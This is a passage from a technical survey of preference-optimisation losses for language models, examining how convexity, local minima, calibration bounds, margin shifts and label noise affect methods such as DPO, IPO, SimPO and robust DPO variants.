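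Starting descent at zero does not guarantee reaching the lowest loss. Suppose five pairs have a feature difference of 1 and one pair has a difference of −10. From θ = 0, descent on squared error with a sigmoid stops at θ = −0.082, where the total loss is 1.45. But the loss peaks at θ = 0.275 and then falls towards 1 as θ increases. The logistic loss has its only minimum at θ = −0.103, close to where descent on squared error stops.

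In this example, the local minimum with the lowest squared error ranks five pairs correctly and the sixth incorrectly. Whether that is better depends on whether the sixth label is right. Small gradients on badly ranked pairs can limit the harm from wrong labels, but they also make a model less likely to learn from correct ones.

Some preference methods don't start from a margin of zero. SimPO has no reference model, so its starting margins depend on the probabilities the model gives before training. With β = 2, if the rejected answer's average log-probability per token is higher by 1.5, the margin starts at −3 − γ. Replacing SimPO's logistic loss with squared error on a sigmoid would start such a pair on the flat part of the loss. The same could happen in DPO if a developer resumes training from a later model but keeps the old reference.

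### What changes with a language model

A language model's scores are not linear in its weights, so a convex margin loss does not rule out bad local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs such minima for networks trained with squared error, which is convex in the network's output. The proof of the well-specified case also fails for a neural network, because the gradient of the score depends on the weights instead of being a fixed list of features.

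On the other hand, large models have far more weights than there are preference pairs. The gradient of the total loss is a sum over pairs,

φ'(m₁)·∇m₁ + φ'(m₂)·∇m₂ + … ,

where ∇m is the gradient of a pair's margin with respect to the weights. If these gradients are linearly independent, the sum can be zero only if every φ'(m) is zero. For the logistic loss and for squared error with a sigmoid, φ'(m) is never zero at a finite margin. Neither loss then has any stationary point, false or otherwise. Independence fails when the pairs conflict directly, for instance if two people judge the same pair differently.

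Even when pairs have independent gradients, gradient descent can leave some of them stuck on flat regions of a non-convex loss. This happened to one of the two pairs with feature differences of (1, 0) and (−10, 1). The logistic loss would prevent this, because its slope is at least ½ in size on every pair that the model ranks wrongly.

In DPO, how easily a pair reaches a flat region of the loss depends on β. Under squared error with a sigmoid, a pair has little influence at a margin of −4. With β = 0.1, it reaches that margin when the rejected answer's log-ratio exceeds the chosen answer's by 40. For 400-token answers, an average gap of 0.1 per token is enough. With β = 0.01, the total gap has to be 400.

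### Evidence from training language models

A few experiments have trained language models with losses that give badly ranked pairs less weight than DPO does. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies DPO's loss by p^γ, where p = σ(m) is the predicted probability and γ is set to 0.05, giving −p^γ log p. The motivation was a finding by Angelica Chen and others that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly before training. These rankings can't come from DPO's margins, which are all zero at that point.

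Liu and colleagues trained two models and compared their answers with those of GPT-4 models. The table gives win rates in per cent on two benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Llama-3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
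| FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO did best in all four columns, though most of its leads are small. A variant that gives more relative weight to badly ranked pairs did worse than DPO. That variant used γ = 1, which changes the weights much more than FocalPO's γ = 0.05 does, so the comparison between the two is uneven.

These results are weak evidence about non-convexity, because FocalPO is convex over most of the range that matters. According to Liu and colleagues' formula, with γ = 0.05 its weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although they describe it as highest near zero. The loss is non-convex only below that peak. The Mistral runs used β = 0.01, so a pair would need a log-ratio gap of about −220 to reach a margin of −2.2. Between margins of −1 and 1, FocalPO's weight is 0.87 to 0.97 times DPO's. If most margins were in that range, the change from DPO was small, and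 it would be surprising if it alone explained the 6.5-point gain with Llama-3.

Lu and colleagues tested losses that are non-convex where training starts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each loss and compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2. DiscoPOP, which has a hump near zero, had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8 per cent and DPO had 12.8 per cent, with standard errors of about 0.7 percentage points.

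Another of their losses, PADLL, is the logistic loss multiplied by 0.9 for positive margins and by 0.45 for negative ones. It jumps upwards at zero, but the jump doesn't affect gradient descent, because the slope is negative on both sides. In effect, training halves the weight of every pair that the model ranks wrongly. PADLL scored 14.9 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues accept non-convex losses but warn that non-monotonic ones may cause problems in optimisation. DiscoPOP and PADLL both rise in places, yet both did at least as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so a non-monotonic loss evidently need not trap a whole network in a bad local minimum. Lu and colleagues chose these losses from about 100 candidates, which may have favoured ones that scored well by chance, although they did not use AlpacaEval 2 in the search.

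The experiments make it unlikely that every non-convex loss ruins preference training. Starting at zero margin may keep language models out of bad local minima, or many pairs may get stuck on flat regions, but both ideas are still conjectures. Benchmark scores cannot settle either, because a model can answer well despite failing to learn a few per cent of its training pairs. A more direct test would train the same model with the logistic loss and with squared error on a sigmoid, and count the pairs that end with margins below −4 in each case. Switching the squared-error model to the logistic loss afterwards would show how many of those pairs it could still learn.

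## Which guarantees hold without convexity?

Most guarantees about the minimum of a preference objective hold without convexity, but most guarantees that training reaches that minimum depend on it. Even a convex loss may have no minimum to reach. DPO's loss, for example, is convex in the margin but has no minimum at any finite margin when every comparison of a pair goes the same way.

### Excess loss and errors in probability

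The regret of a proper loss is a Bregman divergence between η and the prediction p. Reid and Williamson prove that a composite loss with any invertible link has the same regret, with p = q(v).

For squared error with a sigmoid, the regret is (σ(v) − η)². If a model's expected loss is 0.01 above the lowest attainable, the root-mean-square error of its probabilities is 0.1. The same holds with the canonical link, which makes the loss convex. For log loss, the regret is at least 2(p − η)² with any link, so if the expected loss is 0.02 above the lowest attainable, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1.

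The step from rewards to policies doesn't need convexity either. For any reward function, the margins of its best policy equal the differences in reward, so a margin loss has the same value for the policy as for the reward function. A policy that minimises the loss is therefore the best policy for some reward function that also minimises it. Tang and colleagues state this for their whole family of losses.

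These guarantees cover only pairs like those in the data. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that a model's win rate can fall even as its DPO loss falls. This happens if training improves the ranking of the recorded pairs but moves probability to worse answers outside those pairs. Drawing new pairs from the current model would not fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well the model predicts preferences, not how often people prefer its answers.

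### Which losses order each pair correctly?

A developer may care only about which of two answers is better. Suppose a share η of people, more than half, prefer y₁ to y₂. The expected loss at score v is C(v) = ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v), and a correct ordering means a positive v. Comparing v with −v gives

C(v) − C(−v) = (2η − 1)(φ(v) − φ(−v)).

If φ is strictly decreasing, the right-hand side is negative for every positive v. Every negative score therefore has a higher expected loss than its mirror image, so no negative score can be the minimum. That leaves zero, where the slope is

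C'(0) = (2η − 1)φ'(0).

If φ'(0) is negative, the expected loss C is lower at a small positive score than at zero. Any minimum is then at a positive score, so minimizing the loss orders the pair correctly. The conclusion also holds when C has no minimum, as with absolute error and a sigmoid. The difference C(−v) − C(v) grows with v, so C cannot get arbitrarily close to its infimum at negative scores.

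Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign always raises the lowest attainable expected loss. They prove that a convex φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and φ'(0) is negative, so it does not have to decrease everywhere. Without convexity, this condition is not enough, because the loss could meet it and still be lowest at a margin of −3, in which case minimising it would reverse a unanimous preference. The proof above rules this out by requiring φ to decrease everywhere.

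Differentiability at zero matters even for convex losses. One of Bartlett and colleagues' examples is e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. This loss is strictly convex and decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. For a 60–40 split, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so minimizing it leaves the two answers tied.

A loss can be calibrated without being convex. *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) studies a family of losses that runs from the logistic loss at α = 1 to absolute error with a sigmoid at α = ∞. Every member is calibrated, but only the logistic loss is convex.

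Calibration concerns a single threshold, one half. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when it is calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1.

### From excess loss to ranking errors

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so it helps to know how many ranking errors a given excess loss allows. Ranking a 70–30 pair wrongly disagrees with 70 per cent of people instead of 30, an excess error of 0.4. In general the excess is |2η − 1|. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for any non-negative loss,

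ψ(excess ranking error) ≤ excess loss,

where they compute the function ψ from φ. The bound is informative exactly when φ is calibrated.

A strictly proper margin loss has a simple ψ. The expected loss has one minimum, on the correct side of zero, so the best score on the wrong side is zero itself, with expected loss φ(0). The penalty for a wrong ordering is thus at least φ(0) − H(η), which gives

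ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Bartlett and colleagues prove the same formula for convex calibrated losses. The formula depends on the Bayes risk but not on the link. The table shows six losses, each rescaled to equal 1 at a margin of zero.

| Margin loss | Convex? | ψ(θ) | Largest excess ranking error if the excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 |
| Logistic | Yes | 1 − entropy of (1 + θ)/2, in bits | 0.118 |
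| Truncated quadratic, max(1 − m, 0)² | Yes | θ² | 0.100 |
| Squared error with a sigmoid | No | θ² | 0.100 |
| Hinge | Yes | θ | 0.010 |
| Absolute error with a sigmoid | No | θ | 0.010 |

The truncated quadratic loss and squared error with a sigmoid have the same Bayes risk, 4η(1 − η) on this scale, so they have the same guarantee. The hinge loss and absolute error have the best bounds for ranking, although neither recovers the probabilities.

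### What convergence proofs need

All these guarantees assume a small excess loss, which convexity helps to achieve. Bartlett and colleagues note that when φ is convex and the scores are linear, the optimisation problem is convex and standard algorithms can solve it. Directly minimising the number of ranking errors is intractable for many classes of model.

Zhang and Ranganath give some evidence that optimisation matters in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to maximise several versions of its win rate, varying the objective, the penalty strength and how they estimated preferences. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices did. The evidence is indirect because they used reinforcement learning rather than a margin loss.

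Online learning shows exactly where a convergence proof uses convexity. In each round t, the algorithm has parameters θ_t, incurs a loss L_t(θ_t) on some new pairs, and takes a step of size s against the gradient g_t. Let u be any fixed parameters to compare it with. Expanding the square gives

‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2s g_t·(θ_t − u) + s²‖g_t‖².

Adding this up over T rounds and rearranging bounds the sum of the products g_t·(θ_t − u) by

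‖θ₁ − u‖²/(2s) + (s/2) × (the sum of ‖g_t‖²).

If the gradients are bounded and s is proportional to 1/√T, this bound grows only like √T. So far the proof works for any differentiable loss. The last step replaces the products with differences in loss, using

L_t(θ_t) − L_t(u) ≤ g_t·(θ_t − u).

This inequality is the convexity condition that the graph lies above its tangent. When it holds, the algorithm's average loss per round approaches or falls below that of u, whatever the data.

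The last step fails for squared error with a sigmoid. For a single pair whose margin equals the parameter, with θ_t = −4 and u = 2, the loss is 0.964 at −4 and 0.014 at 2, a difference of 0.950. The slope at −4 is only −0.035, so the right-hand side is 0.208 and the inequality fails. For the logistic loss, the difference is 3.89 and the right-hand side is 5.89, so the inequality holds.

The failure can be permanent. Suppose every round brings the six pairs from the previous section. Descent on squared error, started from zero, gets stuck at a total loss of 1.45 on these pairs, whereas the loss at θ = 3 would be 1.01. The algorithm then loses an extra 0.44 in every later round, so its excess loss grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

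### Sample size and curvature

Proofs about how many comparisons DPO needs often use curvature as well as convexity. With linear scores, DPO reduces to logistic regression, and the standard argument runs as follows. Let θ̂ minimise the average loss L̂ on n pairs, let θ\* be the true parameters, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ\*. Suppose that all margins lie between −B and B and that φ'' is at least κ > 0 there. If x is a pair's feature difference, a second-order expansion gives

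L̂(θ̂) ≥ L̂(θ\*) + ∇L̂(θ\*)·Δ + (κ/2) × (the average of (x·Δ)²).

Since θ̂ minimises L̂, the left-hand side is at most L̂(θ\*), and so

(κ/2) × (the average of (x·Δ)²) ≤ −∇L̂(θ\*)·Δ.

The gradient at the true parameters is an average of independent terms with mean zero, so it shrinks like 1/√n. The left-hand side is quadratic in Δ and the right-hand side is linear, so if the feature differences span all directions, the error in θ̂ shrinks like 1/(κ√n).

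For the logistic loss, κ is 0.105 when B = 2, 0.018 when B = 4 and 0.000045 when B = 10, so the guarantee weakens quickly as margins grow, even though the loss is convex everywhere.

For squared error with a sigmoid, φ'' is negative at margins below −0.693, so no positive κ exists once B exceeds 0.693. Even the true parameters produce such margins. If people split 90–10 on a pair, the minority's labels have a margin of −2.20, where φ'' is −0.113. For the majority's labels φ'' is 0.031, so the average over all labels is still positive, at 0.016. A proof can therefore use the average curvature near θ\*, but it needs another argument to rule out solutions far from θ\*. Mei and colleagues' landscape theorem provides one for well-specified models.

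If training does find the global minimum, a different proof doesn't require the loss to be curved in the score. Suppose there is enough data that every model in the class has an average training loss within ε of its expected loss. Then, as Bartlett and colleagues explain, the model with the lowest training loss has an expected loss within 2ε of the best in the class. If the class contains the true probabilities and the loss is squared error, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most 2ε, whatever the link.

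The weakness of this argument is its rate, since ε typically shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Bartlett and colleagues obtain faster rates from strictly convex losses, because strict convexity bounds the variance of the excess loss by a function of its mean. A well-specified model gives squared error the same property without convexity in the score. If y is the label, the excess loss of predicting p instead of η is

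(y − p)² − (y − η)² = (η − p)(2y − p − η).

The excess squared loss of a prediction p over the true probability η has mean (p − η)², and its square is at most 4(p − η)², so its variance is at most four times its mean. This calculation fails when the model class does not contain the true probabilities, and convexity then helps statistically as well as computationally.

### One-sided preferences

Convexity does not guarantee a minimum. If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the expected logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best DPO policy then gives y₂ zero probability however large β is, because β only multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios. The penalty for leaving the reference model therefore has no effect on the solution.

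Labels can be unanimous even when people's preferences are not. If 80 per cent of people prefer y₁, three independent labels will all agree 52 per cent of the time. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are trivially unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older two-stage method is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

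Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved almost all the probability to A for every penalty strength they tried.

A strictly decreasing non-convex loss does not solve the problem, but may slow it down. Suppose the margin of a unanimous pair starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the size of the loss's slope. After 1,000 units of time, it reaches 6.90 under the logistic loss and 4.10 under squared error with a sigmoid. Both margins keep growing, so in practice the result depends on when training stops.

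### IPO sets a target

Azar and colleagues replace the goal itself. Instead of rewards from the Bradley–Terry model, they maximise the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one drawn from the model that produced the data, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The resulting method is identity preference optimisation (IPO), and its loss is proportional to

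φ(m) = (m − ½)².

IPO's target is a log-ratio gap of 1/(2β) on every recorded pair. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and the preference is unanimous, IPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 0.512 for β = 10, 0.622 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1. With DPO, the probability is 1 in all three cases.

When people disagree, the expected loss on a single pair is lowest at m = η − ½, so a 70–30 split gives a margin of 0.2. The implied link is the straight line q(v) = v + ½ for scores between −½ and ½. IPO's loss is therefore squared error on a rescaled canonical link. With more than two answers, the margins must be consistent with one another, and the target for each answer becomes its average win rate.

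The proof of Azar and colleagues' main theorem about IPO uses convexity for only one of the two kinds of guarantee. The loss they analyse is an average of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero at the best policy, which is therefore a global minimum whether or not the loss is convex. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) uses the same argument when the policy must balance reward against a cost. Azar and colleagues use the loss's convexity in the scores of whole answers to exclude other local minima. They also assume that the data can include every answer the reference model can produce, since otherwise many policies minimise the loss.

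IPO's loss rises once the margin exceeds its target of ½, so a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 3 has the same loss as a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −2. When pairs share parameters, reducing large margins can put other pairs in the wrong order. Suppose three pairs have feature differences, chosen minus rejected, of (−1, 1), (10, 0) and (0, 20). The parameters (1, 2) rank all three correctly, with margins of 1, 10 and 40. But IPO's loss is lowest at (0.045, 0.026), where the margins are −0.02, 0.45 and 0.53, so the first pair is ranked wrongly. Minimizing the logistic loss would eventually rank all three correctly.

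Setting IPO's loss to zero for margins above ½ would solve this particular problem. The best margin for a single pair with a mixed vote would not change, and the parameters (1, 2) would have zero loss. But the method would no longer exactly match Azar and colleagues' goal, because their derivation relies on the full square.

### When the model class is restricted

The three-pair example is consistent with Bartlett and colleagues' result, even though IPO's loss is convex and calibrated, because calibration assumes that the model can choose the score of every pair independently. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) describes calibration as a guarantee over all measurable functions, and real models can represent only some of these.

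Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask what remains for a restricted class. They look for a function Γ such that, for every model in the class and every distribution of data,

excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss),

where both excesses are relative to the best model in the class. (Their general inequality also has correction terms, which vanish in the example below.) They prove that Γ must be at least 1 everywhere if it is non-decreasing and continuous at zero. Since a ranking error can't exceed 1, the bound then gives no information. The theorem makes three assumptions about the class:

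- For any pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly.
- For any ε > 0, there is a pair whose two scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. Mohri and Zhong call this equicontinuity, though the usual definition is stronger.
- The class includes a model that gives every answer a score of zero.

The proof uses a single pair of the second kind with a unanimous preference. Take ε = 0.01 and the logistic loss. The zero model has a loss of 0.693, and no model in the class has a loss below 0.688, so the zero model's excess loss is at most 0.005. But the zero model leaves the pair tied, which counts as an error, so its excess ranking error is 1. As ε approaches zero, the excess loss also approaches zero, while the excess ranking error stays at 1. The argument works for any continuous, non-increasing loss, convex or not.

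Mohri and Zhong's theorem concerns only the excess loss, although they write that minimising the loss itself to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. With the logistic loss, every tied or wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.0693 allows at most 10 per cent of pairs to be wrong.

The first two assumptions also conflict if there are finitely many pairs. For each pair, some model in the class separates it, so the class can separate every pair by at least some fixed amount. No pair then meets the second assumption when ε is smaller than that amount. Mohri and Zhong themselves prove that DPO's loss is consistent for finitely many pairs with unanimous preferences, if the model can rank them all correctly and scale up its logits without limit.

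### What a margin shift repairs

One fix is to require every model in the class to separate every pair by at least γ. Mohri and Zhong prove that, if the class also contains models that reach γ and −γ exactly, the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by φ(−γ) − φ(γ). For the logistic loss, this divisor is γ when γ is measured on the same scale as the margin m. Their proof uses convexity to show that the expected loss falls as a wrong score moves towards −γ. A strictly proper loss has this property even if it is not convex, because its expected loss at one input has only one minimum. The bound therefore also holds for squared error with a sigmoid.

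A neural network can't usually meet this requirement. If its preference between two answers changes as the prompt varies continuously, the margin has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore shift the loss instead, to φ(m − γ). A wrongly ranked pair then costs at least φ(−γ), which leads to the bound

excess ranking error ≤ (excess shifted loss)/φ(−γ) + A,

again apart from correction terms. This theorem requires φ to be non-negative and non-increasing, with φ(−γ) > 0, but not convex. The term A is the lowest average shifted loss the class can attain on each pair, divided by φ(−γ), minus the lowest ranking error it can attain.

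A is zero for a class that can rank every pair correctly with arbitrarily large margins. If no margin can exceed K, A is at least φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ). In the single-pair example, K is ε, so this ratio approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The shift therefore leaves the bound uninformative in the example that motivated the shift.

Larger shifts reduce the first term but can increase A. The table gives the ratio φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ) for K = 2. The cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)³, did best in Mohri and Zhong's analysis.

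| Loss | Convex? | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Squared error with a sigmoid | No | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Cubic hinge | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Mohri and Zhong conclude that bounded losses give weaker guarantees, because their ratio approaches 1 as the shift γ grows. Squared error with a sigmoid is bounded and has the highest ratio at γ = 3, but at smaller shifts its ratio is lower than the logistic loss's.

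Disagreement between people weakens the bound further. For a 70–30 split and the logistic loss with γ = 1, A is 0.54 even if the model can output any score. Ranking that pair wrongly adds only 0.4 to the error, which is less than A, so the bound can't rule out this mistake. Bartlett and colleagues' bound, which allows any score, is still informative in this case.

The shift also changes what the model learns. With γ = 1, the best margin for a 70–30 split rises from 0.847 to 1.43, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.81. A developer who wants accurate preference probabilities would have to replace the sigmoid with the implied link of the shifted loss. A shift has no effect with the exponential loss, because it only multiplies the loss by a constant.

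Mohri and Zhong interpret IPO as a loss with a built-in margin shift and suggest that this explains its robustness. But their theorem requires a non-increasing loss, and IPO's loss increases above its target, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Their own method, SA-DPO, makes the shift proportional to how different the two answers are in meaning, so near-synonyms do not need a large margin. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often each method ranked held-out pairs correctly. On pairs with clearly different answers, SA-DPO scored 79.0 per cent, SimPO 78.0 and DPO 76.6. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, SA-DPO scored 70.0, SimPO 65.0 and DPO 59.0. All three methods use the logistic loss, so these differences come from how they define the margin, not from convexity.

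## Do non-convex losses protect against wrong preference labels?

A non-convex loss can keep wrong preference labels from distorting a model's rankings, but non-convexity alone does not protect the model's probabilities. Recovering the right probabilities requires correcting for how often labels are wrong, which a convex loss can also do.

Wrong labels are common. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20 to 40 per cent, whether people or language models did the labelling. The simplest model of such errors flips each label with the same probability ε < 1/2.

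### How much a badly ranked pair counts

Once a model has learned the right preference, a mislabelled pair has a large negative margin. At a margin of −5, the slope of the logistic loss used in DPO has a magnitude of 0.993, compared with 0.013 for squared error with a sigmoid and 0.015 for the non-convex loss from Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiment, with a = 3. DPO therefore keeps pulling the model towards the wrong label at almost full strength, while the non-convex losses exert almost no pull.

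A correctly labelled pair that the model has not learned yet can have the same margin as a mislabelled pair, and the loss depends only on the margin. Suppose labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2, and the model correctly assigns a probability of 99.3 per cent to people preferring one answer. The label contradicts the model 20.4 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of those contradicting labels are flipped, so ignoring them is sensible. But if the model is equally confident in the wrong answer, most of the contradicting labels are correct, and a flat loss ignores them too.

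### Four examples that defeat convex boosting

The best-known argument for non-convex losses comes from boosting. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, built a tiny dataset that linear models classify perfectly without noise but not with it. In the terms of preference learning, it consists of four pairs with two features. The feature differences, chosen minus rejected, are:

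- (1, 0), the large-margin example
- (γ, −γ), twice, the penalisers
- (γ, 5γ), the puller

Here γ is a small positive number. The parameters (1, 0) rank all four pairs correctly.

When 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, the ideal score for each pair is the log-odds of 0.9, which is 2.20. The penalisers can reach that score only if the first parameter is large, but then a convex loss is very high on the flipped copies of the large-margin example. Keeping the first parameter small and raising the second gives a lower total loss. This raises the puller's score and lowers the penalisers' scores. The table shows the best scores for γ = 0.02.

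| Feature difference | Copies | Score under the logistic loss | Score under squared error with a sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.45 | 110 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | −0.14 | 2.20 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.98 | 2.20 |

A model trained with the logistic loss misranks both penalisers, which make up half the dataset. Squared error avoids this because the loss on any single label is at most 1. A score of 110 on the large-margin example therefore adds little to the total loss, whereas under the logistic loss the example's flipped copies would add 11.

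Long and Servedio prove that this happens with every convex, non-increasing, differentiable loss that has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero at large margins. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 50 per cent, some γ makes the best linear model misclassify half the clean data. Neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the weights in advance helps. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which is not differentiable everywhere.

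They also ran experiments on 100 larger datasets of the same kind, with 21 yes-or-no features and 10 per cent of labels flipped. A majority vote over all the features gets every clean label right. The average training error was 33 per cent for AdaBoost (exponential loss), 30 per cent for LogitBoost (logistic loss) and 27 per cent for MadaBoost, whose loss is e^(−m) for positive margins m and 1 − m for negative ones.

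*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm with a non-convex loss, worked despite flipped labels. But a better minimum helps only if training reaches it. On the four pairs above, gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, reaches the good solution when γ is 0.02, but when γ is 0.005 it stops at a local minimum near (2.4, 32), where both penalisers are again ranked wrongly.

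### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear model is the real problem. They extend the negative result to strictly proper losses that treat the two outcomes differently, showing that a linear model can do worse than a coin toss. They also introduce ModaBoost, a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, ModaBoost fails with linear models, but with decision trees or nearest neighbours it learns the best possible predictor at any flip rate below one half.

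The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), concludes that neither the loss nor the algorithm causes the failure. This is too strong, because squared error fixes the γ = 0.02 example without any change to the model. The failure requires both a convex loss and a restricted model. Long and Servedio had already explained that their proof relies on linear models, which must trade off many errors with small loss against a few with large loss. A model that can set every score freely can make the loss equally small on all the errors.

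Label noise hurts the linear model here by making it misspecified. Without noise, the model only has to give every pair a positive score, but with noise, a strictly proper loss is minimized when every score is 2.20, which no linear model can achieve. The decision tree succeeds because all the examples have the same label probability, so a constant prediction is enough. A preference model cannot use a constant, since swapping the two answers has to reverse the sign of the score, but a flexible one could still give all four pairs the same score. A language model is far more flexible than a linear one, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't show that DPO must fail on noisy preferences.

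### Strictly proper losses fit the flipped probabilities

Reid and Williamson study the effect of flips on a single prediction. If the true probability is η, the share of labels equal to 1 after flipping is

η_ε = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η).

With 20 per cent flips, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. They call a loss robust at η if some prediction is optimal for both η and η_ε, and prove that no convex proper loss is robust at any η. (An even split is an exception they overlook, since flips leave it unchanged.)

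Their proof uses convexity only to show that the loss is strictly proper. A strictly proper loss, convex or not, has exactly one best prediction for each probability, so it fits 0.77 instead of 0.95. For both the logistic loss and squared error with a sigmoid, the best margin falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Reid and Williamson therefore say that earlier arguments for the robustness of non-convex losses need further investigation.

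Squared error gives almost no weight to contradicting labels but still fits the same probability, because both losses satisfy the Bradley–Terry condition φ'(−m) = e^m φ'(m). At a margin of 5, a contradicting label has 148 times the slope of an agreeing one under either loss. Squared error shrinks both slopes by the same factor, so the balance between the labels on that pair stays the same. Only the pair's weight relative to other pairs changes, which matters when pairs share parameters, as in the four-pair example.

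Liang and colleagues derive the same formula for DPO and conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant. But the formula applies to every strictly proper loss. It also implies that η_ε − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), so flips do not reverse a majority. If a model can set each pair's score freely and has enough labels for each pair, it will therefore still learn the right ordering with DPO.

### Symmetric losses keep the ordering

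A margin loss is symmetric in the sense used in work on label noise if φ(v) + φ(−v) equals a constant K. (This differs from the symmetry between partial losses in Zhou and colleagues' framework.) Absolute error with a sigmoid, 1 − σ(v), is an example with K = 1. If labels flip at rate ε, the expected loss on a clean label with margin m becomes

(1 − ε)φ(m) + εφ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)φ(m) + εK.

Flipping labels multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the model with the lowest expected loss on clean labels also has the lowest on flipped labels. This holds even for a restricted model class, where flipping labels can change which model minimizes a strictly proper loss.

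The drawback of a symmetric loss is that it provides no information about probabilities. Its implied link is 1/2 at every score, as it is for absolute error with a sigmoid, and minimizing the loss moves the score as far as possible toward the majority label, even when the majority is narrow.

Symmetry also gives a reason for non-convexity. If φ is convex, then φ(−v) is convex too, but symmetry makes φ(−v) equal to K − φ(v), which is concave. A function that is both convex and concave is a straight line, so every other symmetric loss is non-convex.

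The straight line 1 − v is called the unhinged loss. It has no minimum unless the length of the parameter vector is limited, and the best linear solution then points along the average feature difference. That solution ranks all four of Long and Servedio's pairs correctly. But their *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) gives another dataset on which it misclassifies half the examples even without noise. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), with γ below 0.09. The two smaller groups dominate the average because their features are larger. The unhinged loss is robust on this dataset only in that noise doesn't increase its error.

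In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce SymPO, which applies a symmetric loss to DPO's margin. They prove that if a reward ranks responses correctly, the resulting policy earns more true reward, on average, than the reference model. The proof assumes unlimited data and a label-flip rate that does not depend on the content of the pair.

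They also argue that one-sided errors are equivalent to symmetric ones, because swapping the two answers in a pair flips its label. Their example is an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older model. Swapping equalises the flip rate between the first and second positions, but not between pairs. The annotator still mislabels the pairs that GPT-4 should lose and none that it should win, whatever the order of the answers. If pair i has flip rate ε_i, a symmetric loss gives it a weight of 1 − 2ε_i. This weight is negative when ε_i is above one half, so training on that pair teaches the wrong ordering.

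### Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, keep the logistic loss and remove the bias that flips cause. With φ as DPO's loss, their method, rDPO, minimises

[(1 − ε)φ(m) − εφ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The expected value of this loss over the random flips is exactly DPO's loss on the clean label. Since φ(−m) = φ(m) + m for the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

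log(1 + e^(−m)) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The correction is a linear term, so the loss remains convex in the margin m. When 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, the correction subtracts m/3 from the loss, and the best prediction for a true probability of 0.95 is again 0.95.

For log-linear policies and data that cover the features well, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs and ε the flip rate. By this bound, matching the accuracy of clean data takes 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent. Their theory assumes that the developer knows ε, but they suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

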